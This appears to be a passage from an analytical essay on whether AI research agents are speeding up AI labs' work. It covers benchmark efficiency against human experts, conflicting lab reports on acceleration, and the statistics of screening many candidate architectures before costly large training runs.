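Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took the best expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

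This is strong evidence that agents can improve the smallest tests in a test ladder. The budget of 40 chip-hours is less than a third of what Tencent used for one 1.2-billion-parameter run, and the tasks have fast, reliable scoring. The team also tried four of the tasks without showing the models how it would score them, which is closer to the position of a lab that can't see full-scale performance. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

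In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, which would be a problem when testing architectures. A lab could fix this by requiring repeats, but if several labs leave the decision to similar models, those labs may make the same mistakes at the same time.

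Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient agent runs on the benchmark, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so tasks this small may not reward invention. The agents' apparent lack of invention matters less for recognizing an existing breakthrough, because they only have to test somebody else's idea fairly.

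### Whether whole labs have become faster

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. But the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

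The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes AI helping Google's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate data and debug, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. AI could contribute a lot to each of these steps while the slowest one still limited the whole process. Faisal also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models within five weeks, but faster releases don't show that the company recognizes new architectures sooner. The October finding is more useful here because it concerns the whole research process, though AI may have helped more by late November.

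The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as before, but this estimate concerns its models' performance on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models.

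METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as a reason to expect much faster progress soon. METR's observation is evidence that a shortage of compute is not already holding back research as a whole. But research could double in speed while architecture tests speed up much less, because a lab can improve its models through better data and post-training without pre-training a new architecture from scratch.

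eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with the use of Codex. The compute available to researchers also increased substantially, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

### More candidates for the same large runs

AI research agents might not shorten the delay much. If they test ten times as many designs, they will also produce about ten times as many false positives, and the lab will still have to decide which designs deserve a large run. The number of large runs it can afford might then limit how quickly it recognizes a breakthrough, however cheap small tests become.

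Chance alone is unlikely to hide a breakthrough among useless designs. If scores vary between seeds as much as Tencent's did, the luckiest of 100 useless designs will typically score about half a percentage point above the baseline, and the luckiest of 10,000 about 0.8 points. By the rough estimate given earlier, a tenfold gain would raise the score by about 4 points.

Ordinary improvements are more vulnerable to unreliable tests, but extra tests can help with those too. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, one design in 200 is a real advance, and that the lab can do 20 confirming runs. If designs need to pass only one small test to get a confirming run, the lab will find 20 after screening about 370, and one or two of the 20 will be real advances. If agents let it screen about 7,500 designs and it requires three independent passes, about 19 of the 20 will be real. If each small test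 is a single run as large as a Tencent run, all that screening would use only about a quarter of the compute of one confirming run at a hundredth of Grok 4's scale. At that level, a shortage of engineers limits the lab more than a shortage of chips.

The benefit shrinks if 1% of the false designs pass every small test, as in the milder case considered earlier. Only about four of the 20 confirming runs then test real advances. This is the strongest part of the objection, because ruling out those false designs often requires testing them on larger models.

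Agents could let a lab do more large-scale tests by stopping bad runs early. Suppose nine out of ten confirming runs fail, and an agent recognizes each failure after a third of the planned training. Ten tests would then use as much compute as four complete runs, so the lab could do two and a half times as many. But some good designs look bad early in training, and stopping them would create a new kind of false negative. At the 79% success rate at OpenAI, about one in five monitoring tasks would also go wrong.

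A run that the lab finishes still takes as much arithmetic as before. Better judgement can reduce the number of runs needed to find a good design, and better code can make each run faster, but a convincing large test will still need thousands of chips for weeks. Rival labs add more chips, but they rarely publish their failures, so several of them may use a large run to test the same false lead.
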